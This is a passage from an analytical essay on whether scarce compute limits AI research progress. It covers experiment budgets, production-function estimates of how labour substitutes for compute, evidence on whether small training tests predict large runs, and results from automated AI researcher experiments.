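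|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 24 to 32 | $3 million to $9 million |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 to 4.6 | $24 million to $63 million |

One run in each group has to use the unchanged model, so the laboratory could test two or three ideas a month at the size of GPT-4o. A month of these runs would cost between $108 million and $216 million, about as much as a year of MiniMax's R&D compute.

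Even these counts may be too high. Denain and Wu assume that China's H800 chips run at 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in ordinary training and at no more than 20% in reinforcement learning. At 10%, the laboratory could run only eight tests a month at the size of GPT-4o mini.

Both models are also small by the standards of late 2026. Dean forecast that a leading company would finish a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations in early 2027. A test at 1% of that size would take the 100,000 H100e two months or more. If each test instead used a hundredth of GPT-4o mini's compute, the same chips could run 2,400 to 3,200 a month. The value of an experiment budget therefore depends mostly on how small a test can be and still produce results that hold for a large model.

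### When researchers are no longer scarce

The company accounts date from a time when researchers were human, few and expensive. MiniMax spent three times as much on R&D compute as on its entire staff, and Z.ai's ratio was two and a half to one. These ratios show that the companies thought more chips were worth buying at the salaries of the time, but not how they would have divided their chips if researchers had cost almost nothing.

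AI could make research labor far cheaper. Dean's forecast for early 2027 has 400,000 H100e running 300,000 AI copies at 20 times human speed. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, an hour of thinking at human speed would cost 10 to 20 cents. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, or about $170 an hour. Even if a copy needed a hundred times as many tokens as a human for the same work, it would cost about a tenth as much as the human.

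Anthropic may be approaching this point. According to Rijo, the company warned investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* reports that Krishna Rao, the company's finance chief, said the compute its employees use to run models could otherwise bring in billions of dollars more in revenue. Rao did not specify an amount or a period. If he meant $2 billion to $4 billion a year, internal use would take at most 4% to 9% of the company's compute, based on the 48 cents it spent on compute per dollar of revenue in the second quarter.

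Dean forecast 4% for research automation in 2026, so the two are at least compatible. The forecast for a leading American company goes on to the end of 2027:

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
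| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Total compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

In this forecast, the company frees compute for more experiments by withholding its best models from customers and by improving the large model it trained in 2026 instead of training another from scratch. Its total compute grows so much that it still uses over 20 times as much to serve customers as in 2024, and 30 times as much for training runs.

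Dean stops at 6% for running researchers because the company would already have more research labour than its experiments could keep busy. More copies would take chips away from experiments and wait longer for results. Dean estimates that 10,000 H100s were available for experiments in 2024, or about ten per employee, assuming 1,000 employees. In the forecast for early 2027, the company has 980,000 H100e for experiments, but its copies do as much thinking as 6 million people, which leaves only 0.16 H100e for each person's worth of thinking. By late 2027, raising the share for experiments to 35% has increased this only to about 0.23.

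Dean called this part of the forecast a best guess, and its figure for 2025 already looks wrong. Dean expected serving customers to take 30% of a leading company's compute that year, but it took about 40% at Anthropic and 50% at OpenAI. A company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic had by the third quarter of 2026, would give up a lot of money if it cut the share of compute that serves customers to 13%. A state project without customers would have no such revenue to lose.

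Dean's 6% also implies that extra researchers could do very little to make up for a shortage of compute. Suppose that in late 2027 the company doubled the number of copies by taking chips from experiments. Running researchers would then use 12% of its compute and experiments 29% instead of 35%, so it could run about 17% fewer tests of the same size. If the tests were no better than before, progress would slow. But if twice as many copies could make the average test more than 21% more useful, by choosing better ideas or improving the design, the company would gain from the change. Economists use a formula to describe how far labour can make up for a shortage of compute in this way.

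## Economic models of research effort when computing power is scarce

The formula is a production function, which gives the output of a process for any amounts of its inputs. Economists normally use it for factories and whole economies, with workers and machines as the inputs. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applied it to AI research:

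Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, the thinking that human researchers and AI copies do. K is the compute available for experiments. Y is output, the pace at which AI software improves. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. K, L and Y are all set to 1 for a leading laboratory before AI researchers become abundant. At that starting point, 1% more compute raises output by α%.

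Many economists report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). It measures how strongly buyers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If σ is 0.8 and researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about 8% more compute per researcher. Economists call this formula a constant-elasticity function because σ is the same for any amounts of labour and compute.

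### Substitutes, complements and the ceiling

If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements. Adding labour helps at first, but compute eventually limits output, just as a bakery's ovens limit how much bread it can make however many bakers it hires. If σ is exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Each extra researcher then adds less than the one before, but output can keep growing without limit.

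If labour and compute are complements, output has a ceiling. With ρ at −0.2, the labour term L^ρ falls from 1 at the starting point to about 0.25 with a thousand times the labour, and it approaches zero as labour grows without limit. Only the compute term is then left, and output approaches α^(1/ρ) × K. With equal weights (α = 0.5) and K fixed at 1, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so adding researchers could never make the laboratory's software improve more than 32 times as fast as at the start.

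The ceiling is proportional to K, so a state with a tenth of the compute has a ceiling of 3.2. The table repeats the calculation for values of ρ that make the compute constraint milder or harsher. Its last two columns are for the state with a tenth of the compute.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling, K = 1 | Ceiling, K = 0.1 | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Labour needed to reach Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
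| 0 | 1 | none | none | 10 | 10 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 102 | 3.6 | 20 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 81 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.57 | 0.53 | impossible |

At ρ = −0.4, the state could never work as fast as the leading laboratory did with its human staff. At −0.1, it would need only 20 times the laboratory's labour to match that pace, which a stolen model could easily supply. But the ceiling of 102 in that row is misleading, because even a thousand times the labour would bring the state to only 3.6 times the laboratory's pace.

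A tenth may also be the wrong figure for K, which counts only experiment compute. If OpenAI used 30% of its chips for experiments, and a state project with half as many chips and no customers used 60%, the two would have equal experiment compute. With the same shares, if the project had only ByteDance's chips inside China, about 13% of OpenAI's compute, K would be 0.26 and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would be 8.3. With DeepSeek's 2%, K would be 0.04 and the ceiling would be 1.3.

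### Dividing chips between copies and experiments

The table leaves out the chips that AI labour needs. A state with a tenth of its rival's research chips, using the same model and dividing its chips in the same way, could run a tenth as many experiments and a tenth as many copies of the model. By the formula, its output would then be a tenth of the rival's, whatever the elasticity. The elasticity would still affect how fast the state could progress compared with laboratories that rely on human researchers, and how it should divide its chips.

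On the figures in the previous section, an hour of a copy's thinking at human speed costs roughly a thousandth as much as an hour of a junior researcher's time. Suppose a laboratory at first spends equal amounts on labour and experiment compute, and labour then becomes a thousand times cheaper. If ρ is zero, the laboratory should still spend half its research budget on labour, which now means using half its research chips to run copies. The best share for running copies falls to about 24% if ρ is −0.2, and to about 12% if ρ is −0.4.

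In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for experiments, so the AI researchers get about 15% of the compute used for both. That would be the best split if ρ were between −0.3 and −0.4. The forecast is therefore consistent with AI researchers and experiments being fairly strong complements. A state that thought they were weaker complements would run more copies of the AI researchers.

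### What four companies bought

Evidence on σ from AI companies themselves is scarce. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. If they are complements, the response should have been weak. Whitfill and Wu measured it with this equation:

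ln(K ÷ H) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the average wage, r the price of a unit of compute, and ln the natural logarithm. The equation leaves out AI labour, which Whitfill and Wu assume contributed nothing before 2025. They let the constant differ between companies so that a company that always used a lot of compute per employee wouldn't distort the result.

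Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. DeepMind's accounts gave good wage data for 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018. For the other companies and years, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They took the price of compute from cloud rental rates, guessing which chips each company used each year.

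Research compute was the hardest to measure. Whitfill and Wu added up Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each company's models each year and divided the total by three, because OpenAI had reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to all four companies in every year.

With 27 observations, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, when the price of compute halves relative to labour, companies use six times as much compute per employee. If this estimate is right, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a state with enough AI researchers could make up for any shortage of chips.

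### Why larger experiments reverse the answer

Whitfill and Wu then considered a different possibility. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. What matters would then be the number of experiments near the size of those models:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

Here x is the gain from using smaller tests, so x is 1,000 if a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ fell to −0.10 when they replaced raw compute with E, which means adding training compute to the equation. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is consistent with zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

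The answer reverses because calculations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If wages stay the same, the price of a calculation halves and the largest training runs grow tenfold, a test at 1% of the largest run's size costs five times as much as before. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If they were buying calculations, that share grew even as the price fell, so compute must have been replacing labour. If they were buying large experiments, the share grew as the price rose, presumably because more researchers could not take the place of experiments.

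Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. They consider the data for the raw-compute version somewhat better. But adding training compute to the equation changed σ completely, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

That test is weaker than it looks because research compute in this dataset is training compute divided by three, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation and cancel out. The estimate of −0.10 therefore comes entirely from how headcounts varied with wages and chip prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the fixed ratio could make this estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

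They also repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of price | 2.77 | 0.13 |

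The raw-compute estimates vary more than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout. One change in how they calculated prices lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it does not rule out complements. The estimates for large experiments are more stable, but they all depend on the same fixed ratio.

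Readers of an earlier version raised further problems. The method values OpenAI's research compute for 2024 at roughly $30 million, but the company's own figure was $1 billion. An error this large would not bias σ if it were unrelated to prices, but it may well have grown as compute became cheaper. The method also assumes that companies can buy any mix of staff and chips at constant prices, although fast hiring is difficult and large buyers of chips get discounts. Finally, it treats all employees as equal. No company could hire people who think twenty times as fast as others, so companies' purchases are weak evidence of what such researchers could do with limited compute.

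The large-experiment version is less restrictive for a state with few chips than a σ of zero suggests, because the size of a useful experiment depends on the size of the model that the state wants to build. Suppose that its rival moves on to training runs ten times as large, while the state keeps improving models the size of the stolen one. The state would fall behind in scale, but with a tenth of the rival's research compute it could still run as many near-full-size experiments as the rival.

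### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling above 32 if the weights are equal. Most estimates from other industries imply lower ceilings. Epoch AI researchers had used a figure for American factories, σ = 0.7, which corresponds to a ceiling of about six. Davidson gives a range of economic estimates, with ceilings from about 2 to 100.

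Davidson objects that such estimates may not transfer from factories to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, whereas automated researchers could raise it a thousandfold or more. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In addition, AI researchers can test an idea on a small model or stop a test early if it is going badly, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of either.

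These are good reasons to distrust the factory estimates, but most of them do not show whether the estimates are too high or too low. A formula that nobody has tested beyond a twofold change could overstate the benefit of extra labour as easily as understate it. Only the point about small and shortened tests clearly supports a higher ceiling, because AI researchers can run such tests and factory workers cannot.

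After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited labour, Davidson also considered a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful. This is a judgement about the ceiling itself, not separate evidence for it, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could reasonably argue for a low ceiling.

### Changing how researchers work

Labour and capital tend to replace each other more easily over long periods than over short ones. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's explanation that when labour suddenly becomes abundant, firms cannot use it well with their existing methods, but in time they invent methods that suit the new balance. Over the long run, the economy looks roughly Cobb-Douglas, with no ceiling on output. AI researchers that think fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. They would also need only one low-compute approach to work, such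 as better experimental design, better training data or better software around an existing model.

Researchers may need experiments to find out whether a new method works. If those experiments are large, thinking faster will not shorten them much. The long-run record of whole economies does not show what happens when capital stays fixed, because capital grew along with everything else.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, falls in between. In the model, faster coding helps less and less as compute for experiments becomes the limit, but better research taste can still speed up progress because it raises the value of each experiment. The model does not include a shift towards research that needs less compute. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, gives this omission as one reason to expect somewhat faster progress than the model predicts.

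In an extreme case that Davidson calls a toy example, a limitless supply of AI researchers does a neural network's calculations in their heads, so labour replaces compute entirely. This would not help a state that is short of chips, because the AI researchers would use far more compute to imitate an experiment than the experiment itself would need.

### Cheaper experiments

Davidson's most direct objection is that a laboratory can run more experiments without more chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train a model of a given ability with half the compute and so run twice as many tests at that level, which would make it a mistake to fix K at 1.

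A sceptic can reply that laboratories use better algorithms to build more capable models, not to rebuild old ones with less compute. They need tests at, say, 1% of the size of their largest run, and more efficient algorithms do not increase the number of such tests their chips can run. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to learn what they need from ever smaller tests. Davidson also notes that algorithms kept improving over the past decade, even though training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute and so reduced the number of large experiments the world could run.

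The historical argument is somewhat persuasive, but companies also hired many more researchers over the same decade, and they may have made up for the lost experiments. The world total may also be misleading, because a company whose budget grew as fast as its largest model could have kept running the same number of large tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some algorithmic improvements have a much greater effect in large training runs, which makes them harder to discover through small tests that use little compute.

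A state that stole only the weights, without the company's training methods, would at first benefit less from reductions in the computing power each experiment needs. Its experiments would start from the algorithms its own laboratories already had, unless the AI copies worked out the company's methods.

The industry's history counts against the view that labour and raw compute are strong complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the staff of leading companies has recently grown two- to threefold a year. If each calculation needed a fixed amount of human attention, most of the new chips would have been nearly worthless, and companies would have stopped buying them. The case for a low ceiling therefore depends on the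 need for large experiments.

### How much weight compute deserves

The calculations so far give labour and compute equal weight. Davidson treats α, which sets these weights, as less important than ρ, but α changes the ceiling a great deal. Some evidence suggests that compute should get more than half the weight.

If a company spends its research money as well as it can, the weight of each input equals its share of the spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts the compute share between 59% and 75%, with a central figure of about two thirds. By their accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai are at the upper end of that range. Kwa reports a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives compute a weight of slightly less than half, with the speed of research roughly equal to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

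| Weight of compute | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2, K = 1 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2, K = 0.1 | Labour needed at ρ = 0, K = 0.1, to reach Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 54 | 5.4 | 6.6 times |
| 0.5 | 32 | 3.2 | 10 times |
| 0.67 | 7.6 | 0.76 | 100 times |

With a weight of two thirds on compute, even ρ = −0.2 implies that a state with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute could not match the leader's original pace, however much labour it had.

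Greenblatt's rule gives the state its most favourable result, but it applies to researchers who work faster, not to larger numbers of them. If copies thought twenty times as fast as humans and were otherwise equal to the leader's staff, the rule implies that a state with a tenth of the compute would move at about 1.8 times the leader's original speed. More copies at ordinary speed would help less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work.

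### Estimates from 2026

Two newer values of σ are for different elasticities from the one needed here. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, for the elasticity between different research tasks, some of which only humans can do. Tadepalli took this value from an earlier Epoch AI model instead of estimating it. The paper's model includes only inference compute and leaves out experiments. Kwa infers a σ of at least 0.5 from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce, but this is the elasticity between coding and the rest of a researcher's work.

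Tadepalli's model shows how a chip shortage would affect research if chips were used only to run copies of the AI. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and AI can do 90% of research tasks. If its chips run enough copies to do the work of a million researchers on those tasks, Tadepalli's formula gives the laboratory the research capacity of about 207,000 people. With a tenth of the chips, its capacity would be about 68,000 people. It would lose nine tenths of the copies but only about two thirds of its capacity, because the tasks that humans must do limit its research in both cases. A shortage of inference compute matters less when AI can do a smaller share of the tasks.

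Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. They list compute bottlenecks among the best evidence against accelerating progress but offer no new value of σ. They doubt that anyone yet knows the right formula, because it depends on how AI and human researchers differ. Their main question, like that of most of this literature, is whether AI progress could feed on itself without more chips. The answer also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

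OpenAI says the share of its research compute that runs models for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. This growth doesn't settle whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they were complements, cheaper labour should take a smaller share of research spending. But the compute share probably started close to zero, and it may have grown because models had become good enough to take over tasks from human programmers. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish its spending on staff, experiments and AI labour together.

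An experiment would provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving groups of researchers compute budgets of random size and measuring how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, using AI labour to reduce the cost. Their cheapest option is a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

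Doubling the labour is too small a change to show where the ceiling is. With equal weights, it raises output by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 38% if ρ is −0.4, and no manager could judge a difference that small. The answers could at most rule out a σ close to zero, at which twice the labour would add almost nothing. With a hundred times the labour, output would rise tenfold if ρ is 0 but only fourfold if it is −0.4. No laboratory can hire a hundred times as many people for a test, but it could give a small team that much AI labour while keeping the team's compute fixed.

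## Experiments on whether small tests can replace large ones

A project short of chips would have to judge most new ideas by trying them on small models. This might not work well because some of the best ideas save more compute the larger the training run is, according to Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on whether companies with little compute can keep up. One such idea is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The main evidence that savings grow with scale comes from MIT experiments on models thousands of times smaller than the ones companies sell.

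### Predicting large runs from small ones

When developers train a model with more compute, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, usually falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

loss = E + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Researchers find a and b by training several small models and fitting the curve to the results. They can then extend the curve to a model that needs more compute than they have. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by the MIT team of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, measured b at 0.093 for small Transformers. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the loss above E.

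A new method that lowers a without changing b saves the same proportion of compute at every model size, so a single small test can measure the saving. If the method cuts the loss above E by 5%, it has the same effect as using about 1.7 times the compute. If a method changes b, its benefit grows or shrinks with the size of the model, and researchers need tests at several sizes to detect this.

Experienced researchers have made serious mistakes when extrapolating from small tests. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law which implied that developers should use extra compute mostly to make models bigger. Two years later, a Google DeepMind team found that developers should increase training data as fast as model size. Later studies traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models in the original tests. Within the range Kaplan had tested, the two recipes give similar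 results. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at the scale of 2023's models, switching to the corrected recipe was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute, assuming that developers had been following the old one.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and found that most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7 times, but the researchers measured only 7.9 times when they tested the changes together. A project that tested its ideas one by one would therefore also have to test them in combination to avoid overestimating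 their total gain.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs of similar size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale of a notable model in 2023, and estimated that all the improvements they considered gave a total gain of 3,360 times at that scale, compared with only about 20 times for a run of 10¹⁶ operations. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the corrected scaling recipe account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain. They conclude that a shortage of compute can keep researchers from discovering such improvements as well as from using them.

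The extrapolation is the weak point. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the researchers extended the curve by about five orders of magnitude. They also note that few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

An H100 running at 30% of its maximum speed can do 10¹⁷ operations in less than six minutes. Such small tests are extremely informative if it is reasonable to extend these curves so far, but otherwise the study reveals little about large models. The original Transformer paper's results provide one partial check. The curves imply that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, when Google researchers introduced it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses the original results to estimate an advantage of 20 to 50 times. The tiny runs therefore correctly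 predicted a large gain, but overestimated it by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 4.

Small tests would also have shown the Transformer's advantage, since it beat the LSTM even at the smallest sizes. The larger of the two models in "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. A state could repeat that run on a single H100 in about 22 hours.

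Other ideas need a capable model before they show any benefit. Epoch AI thinks training a model the size of GPT-2, released in 2019, to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time. Such training is a form of reinforcement learning, so the model has to succeed sometimes to learn anything. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers it likely that such training works better at larger scale, but finds no conclusive experiment. This may not be much of an obstacle for a state with a stolen model, because it would already have a capable model to start from.

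The state and its rival would also both be using Transformers already, so the past gains would not give either an advantage, but they are a guide to what the next big improvement might be like. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the MIT study, estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year when model size and data stay fixed. A project that never made its models bigger could expect roughly that rate if it worked at the pace of human researchers. Epoch AI guesses that all improvements in training, including better data, amount to a factor of about 10 a year, with a range from 2 to 50.

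### Small tests that mislead

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, tested known improvements on models with about 50 million and 110 million weights, training each model for 50,000 steps. Without modifications, training took under two hours for the smaller model and about eight for the larger one. In the table, a gain of 2 means the improved model reached the same loss with half the compute, and a gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

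| Change to the model | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query and sparse attention let a model relate each token to the others using fewer computing resources. A developer who judged them by the smaller model would have dropped both, though several large models use multi-query attention. The same developer would have expected the last combination to match a 3.5-fold increase in compute, but in a model just over twice the size it matched only a 1.8-fold increase. Sanderson and colleagues classify the improvements in that combination as independent of compute, but a gain that falls by about half when the model roughly doubles in size fits that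 label poorly.

The paper's results for the larger model also contain an inconsistency. Both kinds of more efficient attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's definition. If the losses are right, these changes harmed the smaller model but helped the larger one, and the smaller test was even more misleading than it appears from the table. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

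*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson's summary of the Chicago team's work, says that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. The case is stronger for validating them than for finding them, since Sanderson and colleagues themselves say that researchers may often first identify such improvements in small experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models reduce the compute needed by a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two studies in which the saving keeps growing with compute. The saving is a factor of 7 for a run of 10²² operations in one study and a factor of 20 for a run of 10²⁰ operations in the other. These estimates are hard to reconcile, so even researchers who look for an effect of scale can disagree widely about its size.

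Small tests can make an idea look better or worse than it would in a larger model. If an idea looks good in a small model but fails in a larger one, a state with few chips wastes one larger test. The state will probably never discover the opposite error, in which it rejects an idea that would have worked in the larger model.

### AI agents with small research budgets

Anthropic has tested AI researchers on problems they could study with small models. According to IFP, in one long-running test its models now clearly outperform humans at speeding up the training of an AI model when both have the same amount of time. The test is mostly engineering on a set task, and each attempt gets a clear score.

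The 97% and 23% that IFP reports come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Their agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, which were often wrong. A score of 0% meant that the strong model performed no better than the weak one, and 100% meant that it performed as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. The weak model had 0.5 billion weights and the strong one 4 billion, and each training run took less than two hours. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and scored 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and scored 97%.

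The agents' work cost about $18,000, including compute. Even if the full amount had gone to renting chips at $1.50 to $3 an hour each, a laboratory with 100,000 H100e could supply that much compute in four to seven minutes.

IFP describes the time budgets as similar, but they match only in calendar time. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112. The test therefore doesn't show how well the agents would have done with the same working hours as the humans, or how well a hundred agents would do with the chips that the nine agents had.

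The experiment does show that the agents' performance depended on more than their number. When Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different starting idea, they did much better than nine agents without one, which soon converged on a few similar approaches. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents without starting ideas still closed almost three times as much of the gap as the humans.

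On tasks the agents had not worked on, their best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, whereas Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had closed 78% of the gap. They suspect that they adapted it badly, and they tried only one method. Still, this kind of failure, in which a result from small models does not carry over to a large one, would hurt a state with few chips.

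A follow-up in August 2026 had more success with larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each team had up to 48 hours, and each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip. For all ten behaviours, the selected method also worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The agents produced 1,601 methods, which adds up to only about 800 chip-hours of training.

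Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

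Every method had the same small amount of compute, so the agents' scores rose because they tried many methods and learned from earlier results. In the one run where they could not read each other's findings, their score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. Neither project put more agents on the same number of chips, so neither shows whether extra labour helps when it cannot lead to extra experiments.

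A jump to a model 4.7 times larger is also small compared with what a state short of chips would need. A laboratory that tests ideas with a hundredth or a thousandth of the compute of its final run has to trust that the results will hold across a much larger increase in scale. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many long runs to study them.

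In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly on a large model, an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training data. With about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's score on a behavioural test to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. This suggests that changing how a finished model behaves takes little data, though making it more capable may take much more.

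### Efficient Chinese models

Chinese companies have built strong models with much smaller training runs than their American rivals used. Sanderson and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on H100s and performed no better. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of its very rough guess for OpenAI's o1.

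These figures leave out the experiments. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek used between 12 million and 23 million chip-hours in all. That would still be less than Llama's final run alone used. DeepSeek also invented some of the methods itself, including a more compact form of attention, so a shortage of chips did not stop it from making original discoveries.

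However, some of the efficiency of Chinese models may come from American ones. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, which saves much of the work of learning to produce good answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens this way. For comparison, about 4 billion were enough to distil R1 into smaller models.

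One of those, with 14 billion weights, scored 93.9% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1. On a harder science test it scored 59.1%, compared with 71.5%. The savings in compute vary just as much between tests. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller but does not close it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also attributes most of the improvement in the efficiency of running models to distillation.

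Chinese companies also learn from American discoveries without using the models' output. After OpenAI released o1, its competitors knew that training models to reason was worth the effort, and several did the same within months. The efficiency of Chinese models is therefore better evidence that a company with few chips can catch up than that it can lead.

A state with stolen weights could distil the model as much as it liked into smaller models that need less computing power to run and experiment on, and that keep many of the original's abilities. But distillation does not by itself produce a model better than the original, so the state would still have to find new improvements.

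### Better data and scaffolding

Some research needs few large training runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. They trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ operations, about nine hours on one H100, and compared the results on ten simple tests. At that scale, the newest text improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, and the newest design as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were largely independent, so a project could test data and designs separately.

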